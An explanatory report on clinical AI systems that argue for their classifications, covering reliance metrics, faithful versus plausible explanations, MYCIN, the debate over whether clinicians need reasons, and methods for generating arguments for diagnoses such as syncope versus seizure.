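# Clinical AI that argues for its classifications with the examining clinician

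## What it means for a clinical AI to argue for a classification

A clinical AI system takes in information about a patient, such as an X-ray, a set of blood results or a written record, and assigns a classification, such as "pneumonia" or "high risk". Many systems provide only the classification, but some also argue for it, which means they give reasons and respond when the clinician disputes them.

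Suppose an emergency physician examines a 70-year-old man with a cough and shortness of breath. The system labels his chest X-ray "pneumonia" with a confidence score of 0.87 and displays two reasons, a dense patch in the lower right lung and a temperature of 38.6 °C in his record. The physician objects that the man has heart failure and has skipped the tablets that clear excess fluid, and that fluid in the lungs can look like this. The system replies that fluid from heart failure usually shows on both sides and with an enlarged heart, while this film shows a patch on one side and a heart of normal width. It adds that heart failure does not account for the fever. The physician looks at the film again, changes her mind and orders antibiotics.

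The 0.87 is a confidence score, the model's estimate of how likely its label is to be right, and it gives her no reason for the label. She can take it literally only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 87 of every 100 films with that score show pneumonia. The patch and the temperature are an explanation, which is any information given with a classification to show why the model reached it or why it may be right. They are also an argument, because they state reasons for a conclusion and she can answer them. Persuasion is the change in her judgement that the system's output caused, and it is still persuasion if the patch was fluid after all and she changed her mind wrongly.

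Tim Miller, who studies explainable AI, calls this design "recommend and defend". Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* that the design assumes users will follow a recommendation if the explanation convinces them and reject it if it does not. This assumption does not require a convincing explanation to be correct.

The examining clinician is whoever examines the case and makes the decision, who may be a radiologist, a nurse or a general practitioner. This clinician is the "medical examiner" in the exchange, but not in the United States sense of a forensic official who investigates deaths. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, use a similar scope, covering licensed professionals who take part in decisions about patient care. Because the clinician must review the AI's output before anyone acts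 on it, the arrangement has a human in the loop. People use that phrase loosely, and Strong and colleagues found it alongside "human-AI teaming" and "hybrid intelligence" in the literature they reviewed.

### Four outcomes of advice

The system's advice is right or wrong, and the clinician accepts or rejects it.

| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
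| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

If the man has pneumonia and the physician keeps her diagnosis of heart failure, she under-relies on the system. If he has heart failure and she gives him antibiotics on its advice, she over-relies. Appropriate reliance takes up two cells because it is the skill of both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny. It can produce errors of commission, where someone acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because no alert appeared. Some definitions don't separate this tendency from the over-reliance it produces. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines the term as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, and the European Union's AI Act uses similar wording (European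 Commission, *Article 14*). The distinction matters because over-reliance has other causes. A tired junior doctor reading a difficult X-ray may check the advice carefully and still be unable to see what is wrong with it. The corresponding tendency for under-reliance is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice from a machine that one would accept from a person.

All of these terms describe behaviour or its causes, whereas trust is an attitude. A physician may distrust a system and still judge that following it is her best option today, or trust it in general and overrule it on this patient. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore argue that a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a count of how often people followed right and wrong advice.

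The table has a gap, though. A physician who had already settled on pneumonia before the label appeared will "accept" it, but she has not relied on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, close the gap by recording her judgement before the advice as well as after. First judgement, advice and final judgement can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. They set aside the four in which her first judgement and the advice already agree. The cases of disagreement give two ratios:

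- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where she was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where she was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her own judgement.

An invented example shows why this matters. A physician reads 100 films for pneumonia. She and the system initially agree on 85 of them, and they are right on 83 of those. On 10 films she is wrong and the system is right, and she switches to its answer on 8. On the other 5 she is right and the system is wrong, and she switches on 4. By the four-cell table, she accepts right advice on 91 of 93 films, which looks good, and her accuracy rises from 88 to 92. But her relative AI reliance is 0.8 and her relative self-reliance is 0.2. When they disagree, she switches to the system's answer four times in five, whether it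 is right or wrong, so her accuracy improves only because the system is right more often than she is.

Whether the clinician could have done better depends on the kind of error the system makes. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, if a human can't detect any pattern in its errors, the best policy is to always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the clinician or the system. Judging case by case helps only when some sign distinguishes the cases the system gets wrong. The system's argument can help by making that sign easier to notice, or do harm by obscuring it.

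When the advice is a number, such as a risk percentage, switching is too coarse a measure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the usual alternative, "weight of advice", which is the fraction of the distance a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice. A clinician who starts at 20%, sees a prediction of 80% and settles on 50% has moved half the distance, a weight of 0.5.

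### True, faithful, plausible

People who call an explanation "good" may mean any of three things. It may be true, in that the clinical facts it states hold for this patient (its explanation correctness). It may be faithful, in that it reflects what actually produced the model's output. Or it may be plausible, in that its reader finds it convincing. Each can occur without the other two. Imagine a faulty model that labels a film "pneumonia" because it has mistaken the metal side marker in the corner for dense lung:

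- True only: "The collarbones are intact." They are, but they had no effect on the label and give nobody a reason to believe it.
- Faithful only: "There is dense lung tissue in the top corner, outside the chest." This is what drove the label, it is false, and no radiologist would accept it.
- Plausible only: "There is a dense patch in the lower right lung, typical of bacterial infection." It reads well, the lung is clear, and the model responded to something else.

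A classification can be right even when the explanations for it fail. The man with the metal marker on his film might have pneumonia, and all three explanations would still fail in the ways described.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines a plausible explanation as one that is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding" and a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model". The distinction goes back to the language-processing researchers Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. According to *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), they also argued that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement. Plausibility depends on how an explanation seems to readers, so evaluating it requires asking them. Jacovi and Goldberg treated faithfulness as a matter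 of degree because they considered a strict pass-or-fail standard unrealistic.

*Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for medical imaging, uses these terms differently. It defines "plausibility" as agreement with domain knowledge or ground truth, which is closer to what this report calls correctness, and it uses "fidelity" instead of "faithfulness". A claim that a system gives "plausible" explanations can therefore mean either that doctors liked them or that they were accurate.

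The combination most likely to slip past a clinician is an explanation that is true and plausible but unfaithful, because checking it against the patient turns up nothing wrong. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, work through an example. An exam question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. The language model GPT-4o-mini chose low parathyroid hormone as the likely finding, which fits a genetic condition called DiGeorge syndrome, and cited five concepts in support, the malformations of the face among them. The researchers deleted the jaw and palate from the question and ran it again. The answer stayed the same. When they deleted the heart vessel instead, the answer changed. The facial findings were true of the baby and any paediatrician would nod at them, yet the answer did not depend on them.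 (It is possible that the model used them when they were there and could manage without them when they were not; a deletion test cannot rule that out.)

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) argue in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* that a checklist of facts, however thorough, does not measure an explanation's faithfulness. A model can give a correct answer and a complete explanation even though it reached the answer in a different way. Measuring faithfulness requires altering the input or the reasoning and observing the effect on the output.

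### The common forms of explanation

A feature list ranks the inputs by how much each raised or lowered the prediction, for instance with age first and white cell count second. A heat map colours the regions of an image that most influenced the label. Similar cases are earlier patients whose images or records resemble this one, shown with their diagnoses. Written reasons are sentences that state why the label fits, like the two the emergency physician saw. Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, is text that sets out the intermediate steps from the findings to a conclusion.

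All of these are explanations, but some are easier to argue with than others. A physician can dispute a written reason because it contains a claim. A red glow over the lower right lung contains no such claim, so she has to guess whether the model responded to the density of the tissue, the edge of a rib or a wire lying across the chest.

Forms also differ in where their content comes from. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe *CheXplain*, a prototype that helps physicians explore AI readings of chest X-rays. They separate explanation from justification, which is information from outside the image that supports the result. The emergency patient's fever is a justification in this sense. If the model receives only the image, the fever cannot have contributed to the label, but it may still be an excellent reason to believe the label. If the physician mistakes the fever for part of how the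 model reached the label, she counts it twice, once as her own evidence and once as part of what she thinks the 0.87 already reflects.

### From MYCIN to language models

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and others built MYCIN at Stanford University. This computer program helped physicians identify the bacteria causing serious infections and choose antibiotics, and it could defend its advice. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes three component programs, one that ran the consultation, one that explained it and one that let experts update the system's knowledge.

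That knowledge took the form of if-then rules. In English, one rule is that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a measure of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold. MYCIN worked backwards from what it needed to find out. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could be used to infer an identity, then tried to establish each rule's conditions, either through further rules or by asking the physician. It recorded every goal, and every rule it had tried for that goal, in the history tree.

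*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints a consultation in which a physician questions MYCIN's reasoning. The program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN lists what it has already established (the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen) and prints the rule it is working on, under which the organism probably belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria, if the infection did not come from the hospital. A second WHY moves one level up the reasoning tree and shows that the family matters because it helps to identify the organism. HOW moves down the tree to show how MYCIN established a fact. When the physician asks about the oxygen finding, MYCIN cites another rule and the certainty factors involved. It answers the same question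 about the stain with "You said so" and the number of the question. MYCIN could also explain why it had not drawn a conclusion, by showing what had stopped the relevant rules.

These explanations were faithful by construction, because the text on the screen was translated from the rules that had produced the result. Whether they were true depended on the experts who wrote the rules and the physician who typed in the findings.

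*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by the project's members, traces the explanation facility to a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. Someone noticed that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the system's question to a physician. The retrospective lists five reasons for a system to explain itself: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. It includes persuasion because physicians are morally and legally responsible for what they do with the advice, so they must understand it and sometimes need convincing.

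MYCIN was weak at arguing with physicians. Its rules left out the mechanisms behind them, so a physician who doubted that a conclusion followed from its conditions could get no further justification. It also didn't keep track of the dialogue, so each question had to restate its subject. Later programs from the same group, including systems that critique a clinician's own plan, partly overcame these limits.

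Later systems replaced written rules with neural networks, which learn from labelled examples and store what they learn as numerical weights spread over many layers. Xie and colleagues built their prototype around CheXpert, a network developed with 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients to report 14 kinds of observation. CheXpert contains no rule about dense patches and fever that a program could translate into English. Feature lists and heat maps came into use largely because networks lack such rules. Methods such as LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM estimate which inputs mattered, but researchers have to test whether those estimates are faithful to the network, whereas MYCIN's explanations were faithful by design.

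Large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text, made it possible for physicians to converse with clinical AI again. An LLM can give written reasons for a label and answer an objection about heart failure, and the physician does not need to learn commands. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this fluency to training on a wide range of human writing and further training on human feedback, which together teach a model to write text that follows the patterns of human reasoning. Neither kind of training guarantees that the stated facts are true or that the stated reasons produced the answer. An LLM can give reasons for a separate image model's label without access to that model's workings, and it can defend a wrong label just as fluently.

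## Deciding what the argument should achieve

Before anyone writes an argument for the label "pneumonia", the designer has to decide what it should achieve. It might persuade the emergency physician to accept the label more often, or make her decisions more accurate over a year of patients. It might help her spot films that the model has misread. It might also help her explain to the man with the cough why he is getting antibiotics rather than more of his heart tablets.

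There is a decent case for making clinicians' acceptance an aim of the argument, because an accurate system that clinicians ignore does nothing for patients. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that this gives designers reason to build systems clinicians can understand, even if clinicians prefer such systems only out of prejudice. According to *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians often distrust language models because the models don't show how they gathered the evidence for a diagnosis, and in high-risk cases physicians are unlikely to adopt a conclusion without a visible justification. Some of that distrust is well founded. The LLM in that study suggested a large infusion of fluid for a patient with acute kidney injury after heart failure. A failing heart may be unable to handle that much fluid, so a more persuasive argument for the infusion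 would have made the system more dangerous.

An argument meant to help clinicians detect errors has to be written differently. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review of clinical decision support, considers an explanation useful only if it helps people decide whether to accept, question or disregard the recommendation. Such an explanation has to state the model's uncertainty and known limits, and some clinicians who read these will reject correct advice.

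Patients have different needs. The same review recommends telling them, in everyday words, what the finding means, how much confidence it deserves and whether their choices have changed. Hatherley and colleagues define a justification as an account of why a judgement is a good one, as opposed to why the reasoner reached it. The man with the cough wants a justification, and his fever could serve as one.

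Researchers have studied some of these aims, such as trust and decision-making, more than others, such as safety. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 33 studies that explicitly measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust, and 24 of them reported an improvement. It found 34 on decision-making, of which 23 were positive. Only six measured safety. Two of those reported a benefit, two reported harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

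### Winning acceptance for errors

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with an LLM's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study used two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues devised. When physicians were wrong and the LLM was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and the LLM was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time.

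Those averages combine very different results for answers with and without a supporting citation. When the LLM's answer had no citation, physicians adopted right advice 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 92% of the time. When it had one, they adopted right advice 77% of the time and resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time. Physicians who saw a citation therefore switched to right answers 43 percentage points more often and to wrong answers 57 points more often. The cited and uncited answers may have concerned different questions, so the citation itself may not explain the whole gap. Still, a team that tracked only the adoption of right advice would have missed the larger increase in switching to wrong answers.

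Making explanations less persuasive may not help much. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 lay people judge whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a set income. Some saw only a prediction from GPT-4o, a language model. Others also read the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully between the groups. People followed the model significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, and much of the increase across the explanation groups came in cases where the model was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, and they slowed people down.

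People can also find a cue persuasive when it carries no information about whether the advice is right. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants could see what the AI had concluded from each source separately. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. Participants followed the advice more when they saw agreement, but seeing disagreement did not change how much they followed it. A hospital system that announces "the X-ray and the blood results both point to pneumonia" would give the same kind of cue, so its designer would need to know whether the system is right more often when the two agree.

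The last two experiments used lay people and everyday judgements, so they are weaker evidence about clinicians than the citation result. But all three results agree, and they suggest the obvious alternative of giving the physician a label and good evidence that the system is accurate, without reasons for the label.

### Whether clinicians need reasons at all

*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) sets out two positions on this. Both concern "black box" models, which are too complex for anyone to follow from input to output.

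- **Explanation View:** a clinician is justified in using a black box's output only if she has an explanation that lets her understand why the model produced it.
- **Validation View:** a clinician is justified in using the output if the system has passed the tests of safety and reliability that medicine sets for drugs and devices.

The Explanation View holds that reasons are necessary and the Validation View holds that test results are sufficient, so they conflict when a system has passed its tests but gives no reasons.

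The main argument for the Validation View is an analogy with drugs:

1. Clinicians are justified in prescribing a drug that trials have shown to work, even if nobody knows its mechanism.
2. A validated black box is in the same position, with good evidence that it works and no account of how.
3. Medicine should hold the two to the same standard.
4. So clinicians are justified in using a validated black box without reasons.

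Few people dispute premise 1. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium, a standard mood stabiliser, is still uncertain. The dispute is over premise 2. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications from both sides in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*. They found no consensus and no trend over time, and matched each side's arguments with the other's replies.

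One objection to premise 2 is that a drug's effect carries over to new settings more reliably than a model's accuracy. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but in a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many images because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this is a fault in the model and its training data, which open reporting of the development process would expose. They add that a model can give sensible-looking explanations and still fail in a new hospital.

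Another objection is that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which factors she is weighing. If her patient is much older than anyone in the trials, she can decide not to prescribe it. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can do the same with a black box, by comparing her patient with the people in its training data.

That reply works for age or ethnicity, which a developer can publish and a physician can look up. It works less well for the metal marker on the X-ray film, because no table of training patients would include it. A faithful explanation could help there. If the physician learns that the model based "pneumonia" on a bright patch outside the chest, she can reject the label. Researchers can test whether explanations help physicians catch such errors, but a positive result would fall well short of showing that physicians need a reason for every label.

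Holm's own case against relying on validation alone starts from the patient:

1. Clinicians should make many medical decisions jointly with the patient.
2. To take part, the patient needs to know why one option is likely to serve them better than another.
3. A validated output without an explanation does not give the clinician this information, so she can't pass it on.
4. So validation alone is not enough for those decisions.

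Holm borrows an example from the philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch. A black box ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts and lists the side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why this operation is likely to turn out better than the alternatives. Holm grants that validation may be enough for some other decisions. The argument therefore supports a narrower claim than the Explanation View, and does not settle whether a physician needs reasons for a label on an X-ray.

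Blackman and Veerapen argue against premise 2 by pointing to care that patients already consent to. Doctors treat idiopathic illnesses, whose cause is unknown, and make diagnoses of exclusion, in which they settle on a condition by ruling out the others. By one estimate they cite, up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom. People on this side of the debate hold that informed consent requires information about a treatment's risks and benefits, and has never required an explanation of how it works.

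This is a good reply to anyone who wants the model's inner workings explained to patients. It is a weaker reply to Holm's example, because the woman is asking why she should have this operation rather than a smaller one. Yet she needs a justification, in Hatherley and colleagues' sense of the word. Survival figures for each operation in women like her might satisfy her completely without explaining how the model produced its ranking.

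Blackman and Veerapen pose a dilemma against premise 3. A doctor who has other knowledge to draw on can explain her treatment plan without the model's reasons, while a doctor who has none can't assess those reasons and is relying on the validation anyway. This leaves out the most common situation, in which the doctor knows enough to check a reason but hadn't thought of it herself. Suppose the system ranked the double operation first because of an inherited BRCA1 mutation, which raises the risk of cancer in the other breast. The doctor may have missed the mutation in the record, but once she sees it she can verify it and discuss it with the woman.

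Critics also question whether the available explanations are any good. They complain that a clinician who has to guess what mattered in the red area of a heat map will probably guess whatever she would have noticed herself. Holm accepts this and suggests adding text. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues more harshly that explanations generated after the fact must be wrong, since they misdescribe how the model works. Holm answers that physicists still explain things with the ideal gas law, although it also simplifies its subject. But physicists know at which pressures and temperatures the gas law fails, and Holm concedes that explanations of AI have yet to meet the standard of tested scientific models.

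The Validation camp's other main argument is that requiring explainability can reduce accuracy. The philosopher Alex John London has called a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice", because the lost accuracy harms patients. Blackman and Veerapen argue mathematically that because explainable models are a subset of all possible models, the best explainable model can match the best model overall but never exceed it. This is true, but the difference in accuracy may be zero, and Rudin argues that it is often close to zero for structured data such as lab results. Adding a written explanation to an existing black box doesn't change the model's accuracy.

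The explanation can change the physician's accuracy, and this gives Hatherley and colleagues their best reply to London. Patients benefit from what clinicians do with an output, so a more accurate model does not guarantee better care. Clinicians may reject a model they can't understand, and a slightly less accurate one that they use well could do more good. By the same logic, a model with a very persuasive explanation could do more harm than one would expect from its accuracy.

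Blackman and Veerapen conclude that no argument so far shows explanations to be necessary as long as a human is in the loop, though they find the case against black boxes that act alone compelling. They compare the output to a clinical guideline. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, and doctors weigh them against everything else they know. They seem to be right about necessity. (The law may still require explanations, which the section on testing and responsibility covers.) But a designer who accepts the Validation View still has to decide what the tests should cover. Testing the model alone reveals little about how a physician will judge its answer after reading three fluent sentences in favour of it. If a system argues for its answers, the tests should cover the clinician, the model and the argument together.

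### Weighing gains against losses

A short formula shows what such a test has to measure. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. On those cases, its advice raises people's accuracy by *g* percentage points over what they manage alone. On the cases where it is wrong, its advice lowers their accuracy by *l* points. The net effect is:

*a·g − (1 − a)·l*

Setting this to zero and solving for *a* gives the break-even accuracy, *l / (g + l)*. If the AI is right less often than that, people do better without it.

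Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide figures to apply it to in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They showed 12 photographs each to 623 members of the public, not clinicians, and asked whether the skin mark was a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They selected the images so that the AI was right on exactly 10 of the 12, which makes *a* about 0.83. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and a confidence score, and others also saw an LLM's written explanation. Xu and colleagues report the gains, the losses and the overall changes, while the break-even points and harm weights below are this reference's own calculations.

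| Lay participants | Bare prediction | With LLM explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the AI was right (*g*) | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong (−*l*) | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |
| Net effect by the formula | about +4.7 | about +7.6 |
| Net effect as reported | +4.8 | +7.7 |
| Break-even AI accuracy, against no AI | 63% | 61% |
| Harm weight at which the net effect is zero | 2.9 | 3.2 |

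In both columns the loss is larger than the gain, and people gained overall only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a wrong model hurt people more than a right one helped them, and that the team happened to have trained a very good model.

Because of that five-to-one ratio, an explanation from this AI that adds one point to *g* leaves average accuracy unchanged if it also adds five points to *l*. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, it could add nineteen points to *l* with the same result. The aims of better average decisions and error detection therefore conflict more as the model improves, because a team that tunes for average accuracy will increasingly favour persuasive explanations and care less whether anyone catches the remaining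 errors.

Average accuracy treats an error that the AI causes and an error that it prevents as equally important. To drop that assumption, multiply the loss by a harm weight *w*:

*a·g − w·(1 − a)·l*

The LLM explanation beats the bare prediction by 4.8 points on the 10 cases where the AI is right and trails it by 6.5 points on the 2 where it is wrong. Averaged over all 12 cases, that is a gain of 4.0 points and a loss of about 1.1. The explanation therefore loses its advantage once an error caused by wrong advice counts about 3.7 times as much as an error prevented. Both versions become worse than no AI before that point, the bare prediction at a weight of about 2.9 and the LLM explanation at about 3.2. On these figures, the AI with the explanation is the best of the three options below a weight of about 3.2 and no AI is the best above it, so the bare prediction is never the best choice.

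Whether 3.2 is a high weight depends on which errors people make. Most of the improvement in the study came from participants learning to stop calling harmless moles melanoma. If wrong advice mainly led people to overlook real melanomas, the AI would be preventing needless appointments but causing missed cancers, and many doctors would set the weight far above 3.2. A careful designer would do the calculation separately for each kind of error.

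The thresholds are rough. Xu and colleagues estimate that wrong advice reduced people's performance by 4.8 points more with an LLM explanation than with a bare prediction, after adjusting for other differences, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 9.3. The break-even figures also assume that *g* and *l* would stay the same with a much worse AI, but people who kept seeing it fail might stop following its advice.

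The figures for lay people do matter for one of the four aims, because a justification that the clinician hands to a patient will reach the kind of audience that Xu and colleagues tested. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, discusses patients who arrive already convinced by a chatbot's wrong diagnosis, so that the doctor must talk them out of it as well as find the right one. For the public, Xu and colleagues recommend putting safety ahead of persuasiveness. The primary care physicians in their study responded differently from the lay participants, as the section on the form of explanations describes.

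For clinicians, the citation study supports a similar calculation, limited to cases where the physician and the LLM disagree and one of them is right. When the LLM's answer came with a citation, physicians switched to it more often, by 43 percentage points when the LLM was right and 57 when it was wrong. If the citations caused those differences, adding them improves accuracy only when the LLM is right in more than 57% of such disagreements. With a harm weight of 3, the threshold rises to about 80%.

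## Building an argument from a classifier's output

A classifier's label and score contain no reasons, so a system that defends "pneumonia" or "seizure" needs another component to produce them. That component can fill sentence templates with output from the model, calculate which arguments withstand the objections to them, or use a language model to write the argument.

Sudden loss of consciousness is a good problem for comparing these methods because the evidence often conflicts. The patient may have had an epileptic seizure, syncope (a faint caused by too little blood reaching the brain), or a psychogenic non-epileptic seizure, which looks like an epileptic one but has a psychological cause. Patients have usually recovered by the time a doctor sees them, so the doctor depends on what they and any witnesses remember, and a single symptom is rarely enough to tell which it was.

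### Templates filled from the model

Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025), in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, built arguments for this problem in four steps:

1. They built a classifier, a Bayesian network with 36 variables in three layers. Risk factors change the probabilities of the diagnoses, and the diagnoses change the probabilities of the symptoms. The data came from 300 earlier patients, 100 with each diagnosis, and from 32 annotated clinic letters.
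2. They picked out the features that mattered for each patient. LIME does this by making many slightly altered copies of the record, running them through the model and estimating from the changes in output how much each input contributed. A counterfactual search looks for an altered record, close to the real one, that gets a different label.
3. They checked LIME's top two features against a list of relevant variables that medical experts had drawn up beforehand. If a feature was not on the list, they replaced it with a less influential one that was.
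4. They put the features into a template.

There were three templates, each with room for two features per sentence:

- Supporting features: because these two things are so, the patient most likely has X.
- If this were different: if these two things were otherwise, the patient would most likely have Y. A second sentence does the same for Z.
- Ruling out: because these two things are so, Y is unlikely. Again a second sentence covers Z.

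One patient in the study felt dizzy while playing Monopoly, stood up, grew weak on the way to the toilet and blacked out for less than 20 seconds. The system classified the case as syncope, arguing that the episodes happen only while standing or walking and that lying down can relieve them. It argued against an epileptic seizure on the grounds that the episodes have no clear trigger and that the patient's EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, shows no epileptic pattern.

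The method needs only a working model, a way to query it many times and feature names that read well in a sentence. The output is always short and lists its evidence. But the patient's dizziness began while sitting at the table, so "only while standing or walking" is not quite true. One physician who explained the same case also listed provoking factors among the reasons for syncope, whereas the generated argument was that there were none.

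A more general weakness is that the templates don't justify the step from evidence to conclusion. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided an argument into six parts, which *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) applies to diagnosis. The claim is the diagnosis, and the data are the findings. The warrant links the two, and the backing is the guideline or medical knowledge that supports that link. The qualifier states how sure the claim is, and the rebuttal covers alternative diagnoses and counter-arguments. Liedeker and colleagues' templates supply data, a claim and a qualifier, but no warrant. A physician who doubts that a clean EEG counts strongly against epilepsy therefore has no explanation to check. Her doubt is reasonable, because according to *Syncope in the Emergency Department* (Furlan, Jacobitti Esposito and colleagues, 2024), an EEG adds no clinical benefit to a careful history for telling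 syncope from seizures. The qualifier is also fixed in the template, so "most likely" appears whether the network's probability is 55% or 99%.

Replacing features in step 3 makes the arguments more plausible but less faithful. Suppose LIME ranks the patient's age first, relief from lying down second and standing fifth. Age is not on the experts' list, so standing takes its place. The resulting sentence may be true, and a neurologist would prefer it, but it leaves out the feature that influenced the network most. If the network had learned a meaningless pattern from its training data, the replacement would remove the one clue that could have alerted the physician. A safer design would use the experts' list to flag unexpected features, either by reporting them to the developers or by showing them on the screen with a warning.

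The network may also never have received an EEG result, because its 36 variables came from questionnaires that patients and witnesses had answered. The EEG finding may have come from the annotated letters, which Liedeker and colleagues also used to fill the templates. If so, the finding is a justification for the label but played no part in producing it.

Eight physicians from two epilepsy departments then judged the arguments on ten real cases. For each case, they gave their own diagnosis, their confidence and a short explanation. Then they read the three generated arguments and rated each from 1 to 5 on how comprehensible, plausible and complete it was, and on whether they would use something similar to explain the case to a colleague. Ratings were moderately good overall. The supporting-features template did best on comprehensibility and plausibility. Completeness scored lower for all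 three, and most of the physicians said they would not use such arguments with a colleague.

In interviews afterwards, they gave two main reasons. Nobody had told them how reliable the system was or how uncertain each prediction was, so they did not know whether to trust an argument that read well. They also disliked getting the same kinds of argument for every patient, and thought an ambiguous case needed a different explanation from an obvious one.

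The clinicians' own explanations suggest another reason. Their most common argument was that the case was typical of the diagnosis, followed by ruling out other diagnoses and then listing symptoms, and they often combined these. A template with two slots cannot express "typical", which is a judgement about the whole picture. They gave low scores to the ruling-out arguments, although they argued that way themselves. Perhaps they objected to the features chosen. One of them wrote that nothing pointed to another diagnosis, which is a much broader claim than one based on an EEG and a missing trigger.

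The study had only eight raters, so these are impressions. It also could not show whether the arguments help anyone reach a diagnosis, because in eight of the ten cases all the physicians were right before they saw an argument, and in the other two everyone who answered was right.

### Calculating which arguments survive

Templates cannot take an objection into account. If the physician points out that the dizziness began at the table, the sentence about standing does not change. Formal argumentation, a branch of logic and computer science, studies which conclusions still hold after objections are considered.

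Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave the field its basic framework, which consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Their content plays no role. Two definitions do most of the work:

- A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- The grounded set is the result of starting with no arguments, adding every argument that the current set defends, and repeating until nothing new comes in.

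Let *F(S)* be the set of all arguments that a set *S* defends. The grounded set is the smallest *S* for which *F(S)* = *S*. For a finite list of arguments, one finds it by computing *F*(∅), then *F*(*F*(∅)), and so on until the set stops changing.

Take an invented patient who has blacked out, and three arguments about her:

- A: She has bitten her tongue, so she had a seizure.
- B: She went pale after standing for a long time, so she fainted.
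- C: The bite is at the tip of the tongue, so it is not a sign of a seizure.

A and B attack each other because they give competing explanations of the same blackout. C attacks only A's inference from the bite to a seizure, leaving open whether she had one. Logicians call this undercutting. *The Value of Tongue Laceration in the Diagnosis of Blackouts*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, gives the medical basis. Someone who faints may fall on their chin and bite the tip of their tongue, while bites along the side are more specific to convulsive seizures.

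The calculation starts from the empty set, which defends only arguments that nothing attacks. C is the only such argument, so it joins the set. C attacks A, the only attacker of B, so the set now defends B, which also joins. A cannot join because nothing in the set attacks C. The grounded set is {B, C}, and the system concludes that she fainted.

Without C, A and B attack each other, no other argument defends either one, and the grounded set is empty. In Dung's example, one argument is that Richard Nixon is a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he is an anti-pacifist because he was a Republican. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin's *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics* describes an equivalent way to show the results, which labels each argument "in", "out" or "undecided". Showing a physician "undecided" next to both diagnoses is more honest than forcing a choice.

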